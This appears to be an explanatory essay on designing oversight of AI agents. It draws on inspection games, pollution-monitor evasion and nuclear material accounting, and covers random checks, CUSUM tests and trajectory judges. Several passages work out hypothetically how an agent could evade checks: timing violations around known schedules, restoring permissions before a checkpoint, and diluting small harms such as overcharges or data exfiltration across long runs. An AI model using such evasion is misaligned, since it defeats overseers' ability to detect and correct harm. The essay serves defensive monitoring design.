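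Deterrence is harder when a single success is enough. An agent that could send a firm's secrets to an outsider might gain far more, judged by its own aims, than the firm could take away. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, the overseer has to detect 99% of attempts. If the agent keeps the gain even after the overseer finds out, breaking the rule is worth *g* − *qF*, and the condition becomes *q* ≥ *g*/*F*. Even certain detection then won't deter the agent if the penalty is smaller than the gain.

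Repeated attempts add to the danger. Dresher's game ends at the first catch, which von Stengel justifies by noting that a known violator may face much tighter surveillance. But a firm that merely restarts the same model after a catch lets it try again. If the overseer catches 90% of attempts, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The firm can instead treat a catch as evidence about the model, not just that run, and restrict every copy. For irreversible actions, it can check before the action takes effect, so that a catch prevents the harm even if the risk of being caught doesn't deter the agent.

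### Checks that read the whole log

Dresher's inspector sees only what is happening at the time of an inspection, but agents usually leave a log of their earlier steps. If the log is complete and the judge who reads it recognises the harm, good timing only delays detection.

Avenhaus and Krieger call the corresponding models "playing for time" games. In these games, a final inspection is certain to find any violation, and the violator times the violation to delay discovery as long as possible. Suppose the firm reviews the billing agent's full log after step 200 and can add one earlier review. If the agent knows when that review will be, the firm does best to hold it at step 100. The agent can act at the very start or just after the earlier review, and either way it has 100 steps before anyone finds out.

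A secret, random date shortens this. Measure time as a share of the run, and let *h*(*s*) be the probability density of the early review at time *s*. An agent that puts off its violation by a tiny amount d*s* loses that much delay. But with probability *h*(*s*) d*s* the review falls in that small gap, and the agent then goes undiscovered until the end, which gains it 1 − *s*. The firm makes all starting times equally good by balancing the two effects:

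*h*(*s*) = 1 / (1 − *s*).

These probabilities add up to 1 at *s* = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 of the run, so the early review always takes place before that point. An agent that waits until then goes unreviewed for the remaining 1/e of the run. Since every earlier start is worth the same, its expected delay is 1/e, or about 37% of the run, which is 74 steps instead of 100. With two early reviews, the expected delay is 43 steps if they are secret and 67 if the agent knows the dates. Knowing the schedule helps the agent here too, but far less than in Dresher's game, where it turned a risky violation into a perfectly safe one.

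The firm must also hide the early review from the agent. If the agent can see the review happen, it can decide at the start whether to act at once or wait until the review has passed. Acting at once gains it the average time before the review, and waiting gains it the average time after. These two averages add up to the whole run, so one of them is at least half of it, and a random review time gives the firm no advantage over a fixed review at step 100.

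Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, allow the early review to make mistakes. If it never raises a false alarm, the expected delay in their solution is a fraction e^(−*r*) of the run, where *r* is the recall. With a recall of 0.8, that is 45% of the run, or 90 steps. A false alarm also helps the violator, who learns that the only early review has already taken place and acts immediately. However, a false-alarm rate of 10% lengthens the expected delay by only about one step.

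Deterrence works slightly differently in these games. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the violator gains *d* for each unit of time before discovery and incurs a penalty *b* on discovery. The violator obeys if *b* is greater than *d* times the expected delay. For the 200-step run with a perfect judge, the penalty must exceed the gain from 200 undetected steps if there is only a final review, 100 steps if there is also an early review whose date the agent knows, and 74 if that date is secret and random.

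Some harm doesn't grow steadily with time, so Avenhaus and Krieger also study games in which the inspector wins only by detecting the violation within a critical time. For the IAEA, this is the time it would take to turn diverted material into parts for a nuclear weapon, which ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. For a bad edit to the billing program, the critical time lasts until the program next sends out bills, because the firm can easily reverse the edit before then. For deleting the only copy of a file or sending data to an outsider, the critical time is zero, so the firm can use even a complete log only to find out what it has lost.

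### Random or periodic checks?

Economists have found conditions in which regular checks work better than random ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) look for the cheapest way to keep someone working on a long project. The project ends in either a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which work makes less likely. Each inspection covers past work, and the employer dismisses anyone found to have shirked. If the main job is to achieve a breakthrough, as for an entrepreneur with a new product, inspections should come at regular intervals. If it is to avoid a breakdown, as for someone guarding a nuclear plant, they should come at random, with the same chance at every moment.

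The reason is that an inspection takes place only if the project is still going. Someone who shirks on a breakthrough project prolongs it, and will probably still be there when a distant inspection arrives. A diligent worker may have finished by then, which saves the employer the cost of inspecting. So the employer does better to space inspections regularly. Shirking on a breakdown project makes it likely to collapse before a distant inspection, so that inspection does little to deter shirking. Only an inspection that could come at any moment keeps the worker careful. With the values Ball and Knoepfle use to illustrate this case, their formula implies that the best random policy costs about 24% less than the best periodic one, and the difference can be much larger.

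An overseer who worries about harm from an AI agent is mostly trying to avoid breakdowns, so this result favours random checks. The result applies only partly to AI agents, because the worker in the model fears dismissal and it isn't clear that an AI agent would.

Less precise inspections weaken the case for randomness. In the model, shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, and a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Random timing sometimes puts two inspections close together and wastes one. If inspections are imprecise enough, periodic ones are best even for avoiding breakdowns. If they are fairly precise, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. Each inspection is followed by a fixed period without any. There is some chance of an inspection at the moment that period ends, and afterward the chance per unit of time stays constant until one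 takes place.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, arrive at a similar mix of random and scheduled inspections for a different reason. Their regulator inspects a firm whose quality changes over time, and wants to encourage effort and learn how good the firm is. A constant random chance of inspection is the cheapest way to encourage effort. Regular reviews are best for information alone, because an inspection just after the last one adds little. They give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection and aircraft maintenance as an example of scheduled checks. An overseer of AI agents may also have both purposes, and could combine surprise checks with scheduled reviews of how a model is doing.

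Regular dates also invite what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing", a burst of effort just before the inspection. Ball and Knoepfle find that random inspections at a constant rate become best again if the worker can easily cover up past shirking this way. Whether an AI agent could do the same depends on what the judge examines. An agent that loosened the permissions on a folder at step 35 could restore them just before a checkpoint, and a judge who looked only at the current permissions would see nothing wrong. A complete log of changes that the agent can't edit would still show what happened.

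An unannounced check can still be predictable. Inspections of American nursing homes are typically unannounced, but Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) point out in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that they often follow a schedule the homes can predict.

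## What do people and firms do when inspections are predictable?

American air pollution is a good test of whether people exploit a known inspection schedule, because the government published the monitoring dates in advance and a satellite measured pollution on the other days too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in outdoor air, and states and cities run the monitors that show whether each county complies. Many monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year for a site that measured every day and $21,000 for one that measured every sixth day. The EPA let hundreds of sites measure only every sixth day, and it published a calendar of the dates each year.

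*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used readings from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. The readings covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. A six-day monitoring cycle falls on every weekday equally often, so weekly habits such as commuting can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

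Particle levels were 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the five unmonitored days, which did not differ significantly from one another. This gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it varied with a county's readings in the previous month. It was more than 7% when those readings had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when they were far below the limit. If ground-level pollution followed the satellite readings, a county with a true average of 15.5 and a gap of 7% would record about 14.6 and seem to comply.

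When a county breaks the limit, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and its local government can lose federal money for roads. But the EPA penalises whole counties, so a single factory has little reason to cut its emissions on monitored days. Zou therefore looked at local governments, which issue warnings on high-pollution days asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't fully explain why pollution was lower on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can probably move production from one day to another. Coal power plants, which often run around the clock, can't do that cheaply. But Zou had no direct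 record of factories scheduling production around the monitoring calendar.

### How Zou tested other explanations

Zou found no gap between the same two sets of dates near sites that measured every day. There was also none around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limits. Around 490 six-day sites that later closed, the gap averaged 2.1% while they were running and disappeared after they shut down. Deliberate avoidance is a much more plausible explanation than weather, traffic or a satellite quirk, which would have to follow a six-day cycle, occur only where a reading could lead to a penalty, and stop when the monitor did.

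After the closures, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. It seems that polluters had cut back briefly for the measurement and did not make up for it later. The published schedule therefore improved the air on one day in six, an average improvement of about 0.3% over the whole cycle.

At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency of checks could greatly reduce this behaviour. However, Zou detected a response at every-third-day sites far from any daily monitor.

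### The inspector general's report

Zou's study led the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to do its own analysis, as an assistant inspector general explained in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). The office's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared estimated pollution at 877 sites on days when each site was running and days when it was not, from 2016 to 2020. The estimates came mainly from a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground readings.

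Of the 423 sites that measured intermittently, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when they were offline, and only 17 had worse air when they were online. Among sites that measured daily, 22 had worse air offline and 24 had worse air online. After the office accounted for the gaps, 31 sites went from meeting the current annual limit to exceeding it.

The office's national averages are harder to interpret. Pollution was about 9% higher near every-third-day sites when they were offline, and 4% higher near daily sites. The result was inconclusive for every-sixth-day sites, where Zou had found the effect. The findings might differ because the office studied later years, didn't remove wildfire days, or used records of when sites actually ran, which mix planned days off with breakdowns. The model also uses readings from ground monitors, so its estimates might change somewhat whenever a monitor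 is off, even if pollution doesn't. The office acknowledges that its pollution estimates may be inaccurate and says it found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

The office recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and regularly screen for suspicious sites using independent data. The EPA agreed to both. It stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised a screening tool by the end of January 2026. But it also said its own analyses did not support the office's findings. The office replied that the EPA had not shared those analyses.

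Withholding the calendar may not achieve much, because state and local agencies run the monitors and so still receive it, and Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that local governments are among those responding to the schedule. Anyone who knows one date can also work out the rest if the EPA keeps to a fixed cycle. The theory of inspection games suggests that random dates announced at short notice would be harder to exploit, but Zou notes that they would make the fieldwork difficult to organise.

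A polluter may be able to manipulate even a continuous monitor if it can see the readings. The office describes a company in Texas that received data from the state every five minutes. According to a press report, the company used the data to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after hearing an allegation of this kind.

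### Monitors that stop when pollution is expected

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. Around that time, a pollution monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City was out of action for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault.

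Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether this monitor tended to stop when the air was bad. It normally produced data on 88% of days, but the rate was about 28 percentage points lower on days when Jersey City had issued a pollution alert. The researchers then moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. In 1.4% of these trials, chance produced a change as large as the one they had found in the week around the real alerts.

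They repeated the test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. It flagged 11.7% of them, when chance alone would produce 5%. Perhaps two fifths of the flagged monitors were therefore flagged by chance, and a flag is weak evidence about any single monitor. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because the flags were concentrated in certain places. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few of the many in Chicago and Philadelphia. Flags were also more common in counties that had broken the limits. Estimates based on neighbouring monitors suggest that the air near flagged monitors, but not near the others, was worse on days without readings.

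State and local agencies can do this because they run the monitors and often forecast the pollution. They also bear the costs if their county breaks the limit. The rules typically let a monitor miss a quarter of its scheduled readings, and the EPA ignores the missing days. EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be doing maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. The researchers reply that this doesn't fit the data because the monitors then missed the peak. They also couldn't predict the gaps from the weather.

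One proposal is that regulators fill in missing readings with estimates. The EPA's Acid Rain Program has a much harsher rule for power plants. If a plant's monitor captures less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the EPA can replace a missing reading with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Gaps in the data then tend to hurt the plant, and plants captured about 99.4% of readings between 2015 and 2019. A firm that runs AI agents could treat a missing log or a skipped check as a failed one. It would have to investigate some accidental crashes, but an agent would gain nothing by causing a gap.

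Handing the checks to outsiders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that when China transferred local pollution monitoring stations to private firms, local governments began buying significantly more from the firms assigned to them.

### When people can see that a check is under way

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Each visit takes a week, and staff know it is happening, according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during these weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1.7 million Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals (Medicare is a public insurance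 scheme mainly for older people).

Of the patients admitted during a surprise inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.22 points, but when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes in the shuffled data. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. So the inspectors didn't see an ordinary week, even though their visits were a surprise. It isn't clear what staff did differently, because the researchers found no significant change in infections or other safety measures.

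People also respond to the quality of a check. Dutch Coast Guard aircraft use radar to find oil that ships have illegally discharged into the North Sea. After dark, the observer can't confirm by eye what the radar shows, so the ship's crew can contest the evidence in court. Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, studied surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011 and found a sudden increase in discharges after sunset. Because the time of sunset changes with the seasons, Vollaard could distinguish evasion from the crews' daily routines. A 2015 version of the paper reports this increase only for the years after 1999, when discharges had already become much rarer, so the amount of oil involved was fairly small.

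*Unseen annihilation* (Kastoryano and Vollaard, 2023) found a larger response among Dutch fishing crews. The inspection ship does not patrol for about 19 weeks a year because of holidays, maintenance and commitments abroad. Nets with an illegally fine mesh catch more small fish, so fish sizes recorded at auction can reveal their use without anyone boarding a vessel. The paper compared neighbouring weeks from 2017 to 2019 and estimated that about 14% of vessels used illegal nets because the ship was away. For every extra adult sole these crews caught, they caught and threw back about 17 undersized ones. These figures leave out crews who used illegal nets whether or not the ship was on patrol.

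### What carries over to AI agents

The people in all of these studies had fairly obvious motives. Zou knew which monitors could lead to a penalty, and could therefore check that the gap disappeared around those that couldn't. Nobody knows an AI agent's motives that well, or whether it has any reason to avoid a check. Finding that an agent behaves the same on checked and unchecked steps of routine work is therefore weak evidence about more important work. Zou found no difference between monitored and unmonitored days in counties with clean air, presumably because nobody there had anything to gain. An agent might likewise show no difference until it has a task on which misbehaving would serve some aim of its own.

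Polluters also had years to learn when air readings were taken. An AI agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, and the firm using it largely decides what it can read. The agent could still learn about the checks from its instructions, from files it opens, from having to wait for approval, or through training. But the firm can judge logged steps afterwards, whereas a missed air reading can't be taken later. Hospital staff apparently improved their behaviour when inspectors arrived, but an agent can't do that for steps it has already taken.

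In other ways, the human studies may understate the risk. An agent can change its behavior from one step to the next far more easily than a coal plant can slow down for a day. Most fishing crews did not change their nets when the patrol ship was away, but if one copy of a model tends to exploit gaps between checks, the other copies probably do too, and a firm may run thousands of them.

Zou's method may be more useful to overseers than the 1.6% figure. A firm could tell an agent which steps it will check, secretly judge a sample of the others, and compare the rates of harm in the two groups. It should choose the announced steps at random, because otherwise they might be easier or harder than the rest. If 1% of announced steps and 2% of the others were harmful, the firm would have to judge about 2,300 steps of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if harmful steps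 tend to cluster.

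## Can harm be spread over steps that each look acceptable?

Most of the checks discussed so far classify a single step as acceptable or not. An agent can pass all of them and still do harm by taking many steps that are each only slightly wrong. Suppose the billing agent, while fixing the date code, makes 50 small edits that each round some customers' charges up by a few cents. A judge might find every edit a little odd but still accept it. The overseer then has 50 verdicts of "acceptable" and no record of the judge's doubts. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, point out that reducing measurements to pass or fail is simple but loses information.

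To keep that information, the judge can give each step a suspicion score. Suppose scores on harmless steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful steps score 0.5 higher on average. A harmful step then outscores a harmless one only 64% of the time. If the overseer flags any step that scores above 3, each harmful step has a 0.6% chance of being flagged, and 50 harmful steps have only a 27% chance of producing any flag. A lower threshold would catch more harmful steps but also cause more false alarms, and 50 harmless steps already have a 6.5% chance of producing one.

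Adding up the scores works much better. The total for 50 harmless steps averages 0, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The total for 50 harmful steps averages 25, which is 3.5 standard deviations higher. An overseer who raises the alarm when the total exceeds 10.7 has the same 6.5% chance of a false alarm and catches the harm 98% of the time. This works because the average total grows in proportion to the number of harmful steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

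### Page's cumulative sum

A total at the end of the run comes too late to stop anything. It also includes all the harmless steps from before the harm began. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with both problems reasonably well. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* sets out the rule. The running total starts at zero. At each step the overseer adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance *a*, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

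new total = max(old total + score − *a*, 0).

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *h*. A rule of thumb sets the allowance at half the shift that the overseer wants to detect, which here gives 0.25. Six steps might go like this:

| Step | Score | Old total + score − 0.25 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
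| 5 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, a harmless step lowers the total by 0.25 and a harmful step raises it by 0.25. Resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative stops an agent from building up credit with harmless steps. Without the reset, 100 harmless steps would lower the total to about −25, and later harmful steps would have to make up that whole amount before the total rose above zero.

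The limit determines how long the overseer waits for an alarm and how many alarms are false. A standard approximation gives these averages for an allowance of 0.25:

| Limit *h* | Harmless steps per false alarm | Harmful steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 13 |
| 6 | 250 | 21 |
| 8 | 740 | 29 |
| 10 | 2,070 | 37 |
| 12 | 5,700 | 45 |

Raising the limit by 2 makes false alarms roughly three times as rare and delays the alarm by only about eight harmful steps. With a limit of 10, fewer than one in ten harmless 200-step runs would set off the alarm. The threshold of 3 on single steps gives a false alarm about as often as the CUSUM with a limit of 8, once every 740 steps or so, but it takes an average of 161 harmful steps to raise the alarm, compared with 29 for the CUSUM.

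That delay would be acceptable for small overcharges that the firm can refund, but much less so for records sent out of the firm a few at a time. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, report that running tests like this detect a loss sooner on average than fixed-length tests. But according to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, so inspectors have to compare procedures on particular patterns of loss.

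The CUSUM is also a poor test for a single blatant act. A step that scores 5 would exceed the threshold of 3 immediately, but it adds only 4.75 to the running total, which could easily stay below a limit of 8. The total also grows very little if harmful steps raise the average score by less than the allowance. Sandia suggests running two tests on the same data, one tuned to abrupt losses and one to slow ones. An overseer could do this with almost no extra effort, because most of the work is in obtaining the scores. But each test needs a somewhat higher limit to keep the combined false alarms down.

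### Dilution in long trajectories

In the first example all 50 steps were harmful. In a real trajectory most steps are ordinary work, and each of them adds noise to the total. If *k* of the *n* steps are harmful and each raises the average score by *μ*, the total rises by *kμ* and its standard deviation is √*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is therefore only

*kμ* / √*n*.

The same 50 harmful steps become much harder to detect as the run gets longer, if the overseer keeps the chance of a false alarm at 6.5%:

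| Steps in the run | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 98% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 500 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 2,347 | 0.5 | 16% |

The last row shows the median length that Desai and colleagues report for large software projects. At that length, the test is little better than raising alarms at random.

By the same formula, an agent could take about 43 harmful steps in a run of 200, and about 146 in a run of 2,347, before the chance of detection rose above one half. The second run is nearly twelve times as long but allows about 3.4 times as many harmful steps. If harm makes up a constant share of the steps, as when an agent skims a little from every transaction, a longer run makes detection more likely, because the shift grows with √*n*. The dangerous case is therefore a limited amount of harm in a very long run.

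A CUSUM reduces dilution if the harmful steps come together, because it discards most of the harmless steps before them. By a rough calculation, it has about an even chance of detecting 50 consecutive harmful steps among 2,347, compared with 16% for the plain total with the same chance of a false alarm. This advantage disappears if the harmful steps are scattered. When one step in four is harmful, the average score rises by only 0.125, which is below the allowance, so the running total keeps falling back to zero.

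Another remedy is to group steps by the resource they affect, such as a file, a database table or a customer account, and keep a separate total for each. Suppose the 50 edits all change the price table, and only 60 of the 2,347 steps touch that table. The edits then shift that group's total by 25/√60, or 3.2 standard deviations. With 20 such groups, each needs a stricter limit to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 6.5%, but the overseer still catches the harm about 70% of the time.

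Monitoring each group of steps separately works only if the harm is concentrated in a few groups. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant that recycles nuclear fuel, with a CUSUM on each of 13 vessels and another on the plant as a whole. Raising the alarm on the highest of the 14 results worked best when material went missing from one place, but using their average worked better when the loss was spread over all the vessels. They argue that finer monitoring will always do worse than a simple total against some pattern of loss. An AI agent is also harder to monitor this way because a single command can affect hundreds of files, so the overseer may not know which group a step belongs to.

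### Evidence from nuclear accounting

Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel, because inspectors have long had to worry about someone taking a little material at a time. A plant's accountants periodically calculate a material balance: the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out and the closing stock. If nothing is missing, the balance should be zero apart from measurement error. *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues, 1982) distinguishes an abrupt diversion, such as a large amount taken within a week, from a protracted one, in which small amounts add up over perhaps a year.

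Burr and colleagues compared a test on each year's balance with Page's CUSUM, which continues from one year to the next. They set both to give about one false alarm in 20 years. In the table, a "full loss" is 3.3 times the standard deviation of the measurement error in the balance:

| Loss | Yearly test | Page's CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss within one balance period | 95% | 99% |
| Half of that, within one balance period | 50% | 96% |
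| Full loss spread over months 7 to 18 | 75% | 79% |

The yearly test does worse on the spread loss because half of the loss falls in each year. Each half is just large enough to have an even chance of detection, so both go undetected one time in four. If a firm resets its suspicion total at the start of every task, an agent could similarly divide the harm between two tasks. Carrying the total over avoids this, provided the firm can link the tasks to the same model or customer.

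Page's test detects abrupt losses much better than the yearly test does, but it detects the spread loss only slightly better. Burr and colleagues accept that slow diversion will always be harder to detect. Running a yearly CUSUM alongside the continuous one raised detection of the spread loss to 88% in their simulations. A moving 12-month total reached 95%, but its users would have to know in advance that the loss would last 12 months.

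Argentesi and colleagues tried to do without such knowledge by testing every run of consecutive balances. With 25 balances there are 325 such runs, and a 200-step trajectory would have 20,100. Testing so many runs increases the chance of a false alarm, but the overlap between them limits the increase. With the chance of a false alarm held at 5%, their method detected an abrupt loss of about three standard deviations 53% of the time. If they had known which balance period to test, they would have detected it over 90% of the time.

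Drawing up balances more often doesn't necessarily help either. It reveals abrupt losses sooner, but Burr and colleagues cite work showing that less frequent balances are better at detecting slow ones. Even a good total can be too noisy for its purpose. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with measurement errors of 0.3%, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it were around ten times the 8 kg they treat as significant. A long agent trajectory has the same problem of scale.

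### Item-by-item tests against summed tests

Inspectors who check a store of containers have a similar choice. They can compare the operator's figure for each container with their own measurement and raise the alarm if any single difference is large. Or they can add up the differences and test the total. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, simulated both for a store of 200 items of which inspectors measure 30:

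| Falsified items among 200 | Item-by-item test | Summed test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 17% |
| 30 | 8% | 15% |
| 40 | 6% | 14% |

The model divides a fixed loss among the falsified items, so each difference gets smaller as the number of items grows. Spreading the loss over 40 items instead of 20 cuts the detection rate of the item-by-item test by about two thirds but barely affects the summed test. All the rates are low because the example assumes large measurement errors. The paper does not set the two tests to the same false alarm rate, so the trend down each column is more informative than the gap between the columns.

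The IAEA calculates the probability of detecting small defects spread over many items, as described in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021). But its sampling plans assumed item-by-item tests as recently as 2023, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies adding a summed test, because it is better at detecting small falsifications of many items, and examines whether inspectors could then measure fewer items.

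### Errors that the steps share

All of these totals depend on errors cancelling out. But a scale that reads slightly high does so for every container, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of containers. Burr, Krieger and colleagues show that taking more measurements can't reduce this part of the error. In an example from Argentesi and colleagues, a single balance had a standard deviation of 0.24. If the errors had been independent, the standard deviation for the sum of 25 balances would have been about 1.2. It was 3.61 because the instruments' biases stayed the same throughout.

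AI judges probably have biases of this kind. A judge might distrust one agent's style of writing code, or give higher scores to every step of a task that involves payments. Suppose the bias shifts every score in a run by the same amount, and this amount varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. That is small compared with the noise on a single step, but if the overseer keeps the chance of a false alarm at 6.5%, the chance of catching a run in which all 50 steps are harmful drops from 98% to about 50%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would still be 91%. Before relying on totals, a firm should measure how much its judge's average score varies from one harmless run to another.

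One solution is to estimate the instruments' biases during normal operation and subtract them before testing for losses. Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, did this with Page's test in a detailed computer model of a plant. When they simulated the removal of 8 kg of plutonium over 300 hours, the alarm came after about 25 hours, when roughly 0.7 kg had gone. The test also detected a slower loss over 1,600 hours, but only after they had changed its settings for that part of the plant. To save computing time, they ran the test only in areas where they had programmed a loss, so the results don't show how often tests running across a whole plant would raise a false alarm.

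Anti-doping authorities use a person's own history in a similar way. The World Anti-Doping Agency's athlete biological passport tracks blood markers such as haemoglobin over years and compares each new sample with the range predicted from the athlete's earlier ones. Experts then review unusual profiles. One athlete's values usually vary much less than values across healthy people, so a personal range can be tighter than a limit that has to suit everyone.

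An invented example shows how much it can help to compare athletes with their own past readings. Suppose an athlete's readings vary with a standard deviation of 1, athletes' averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2, and doping raises a reading by 3. A single limit for all athletes that wrongly flags 1% of clean samples would catch 16% of doped ones. A limit based on each athlete's own average would catch 75% if that average were known exactly, and 66% if it were estimated from only five earlier samples.

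For an AI agent, the equivalent history would be the same model's earlier runs on similar tasks. A firm can collect far more of these than a laboratory can collect blood samples. With both methods, though, harm that was present from the start becomes part of the baseline and looks normal, as when an athlete was already doping when the passport began or a model has always padded its customers' bills. The firm would have to build its baseline from runs that people have examined carefully, and build a new one whenever it changes the model or the judge.

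### Harm that exists only in the combination

Each overcharging edit adds a little damage, so reversing half of the edits would undo about half of the harm. Other harm occurs only when steps are combined. The agent that loosened a folder's permissions, copied real customer records there as test data and later uploaded the folder took three steps that could each be part of normal work. If it had skipped either the copying or the upload, no records would have left the firm.

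If a judge scores such steps separately, they may look no more suspicious than ordinary steps. In that case *μ* is zero, and so is *kμ*/√*n*, however many steps there are. Adjusting the allowance or the limit won't help, because the scores contain no evidence to add up.

Instead, the judge needs context. With a record of what the agent put in the folder, it can recognise the upload at step 170 as harmful from that step alone. An overseer could keep a record of what each resource contains and who can read it, which is more practical than examining every combination of steps, since 200 steps contain 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. As soon as the agent copies customer records into a folder, software could mark the folder as confidential, mark any copies, and stop marked files from leaving the firm. Grouping steps by resource also helps, because a judge could read the three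 steps that concern the folder without the other 197. These methods can fail if the firm's list of forbidden outcomes or its record of where data has gone is incomplete. For example, an agent that summarises the records in its own words, even innocently, may produce an unmarked file.

An older approach looks for unusual sequences. DuMouchel (1999), in *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, checked how often one of a user's commands followed another against a profile of that user's past behaviour. This can reveal an odd order of commands even when each command is common. But it only examines consecutive commands, and in the example 55 steps separate the change of permissions from the copying, and another 80 separate the copying from the upload. An unusual order is also not necessarily harmful, especially for an agent that constantly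 meets new tasks.

### Judging end states and whole trajectories

An overseer can also ignore the individual steps and compare the state of the system before and after the run, as Khurdi did with the databases in tests of office agents. If the task was to correct some dates but the total of all bills has risen by 2%, the comparison shows the change whether the agent made it in one step or 50. Ordinary steps add no noise to the comparison, so they don't dilute the signs of harm. The end state can also reveal harm from a combination of steps, such as customer records in a folder that anyone can read.

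But comparing end states misses anything the agent has undone by the end, and it may miss data that has left the system, since sending out a copy leaves the original unchanged. It also doesn't show what else the agent did along the way. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every part of its task but at one point spent 59 steps on unrelated actions. Those steps seem to have been merely wasteful, but someone had to look at the trajectory to find that out.

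A judge that reads the whole trajectory at once has, in principle, the information it needs to recognise both additive and combined harm. In OSWorld-Pro, the best such judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, correctly decided whether the agent had completed a given part of the task 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator. So today's models can keep track of what an agent has achieved over a run of about 55 steps.

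The same judge was much weaker at recognising when part of the task was impossible, for instance because a file or menu option did not exist. It scored 61.9 out of 100, against 91.6 for people. Human annotators considered the relevant part impossible at 15.3% of steps, and the judge at only 5.1%. Without reasoning, the model did so at 9.7% of steps, so reasoning made it less likely to label a part impossible. Wang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective, and people also agreed less on it. Even so, a judge that tends to miss problems would be a worry for anyone using it to look for harm.

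These results don't measure how well a judge detects harm, because the researchers removed tasks that raised safety concerns before annotation began. They also gave the judge a list of the parts of each task, so it didn't have to work out what to look for. Rahman and colleagues gave their models no such list, which is probably closer to an overseer's situation, and even the best model usually failed to find the first mistake. A firm can partly make up for the lack of a list by asking specific questions, such as whether any customer's charge changed for a reason other than the date, but it can only ask about harms it has thought of.

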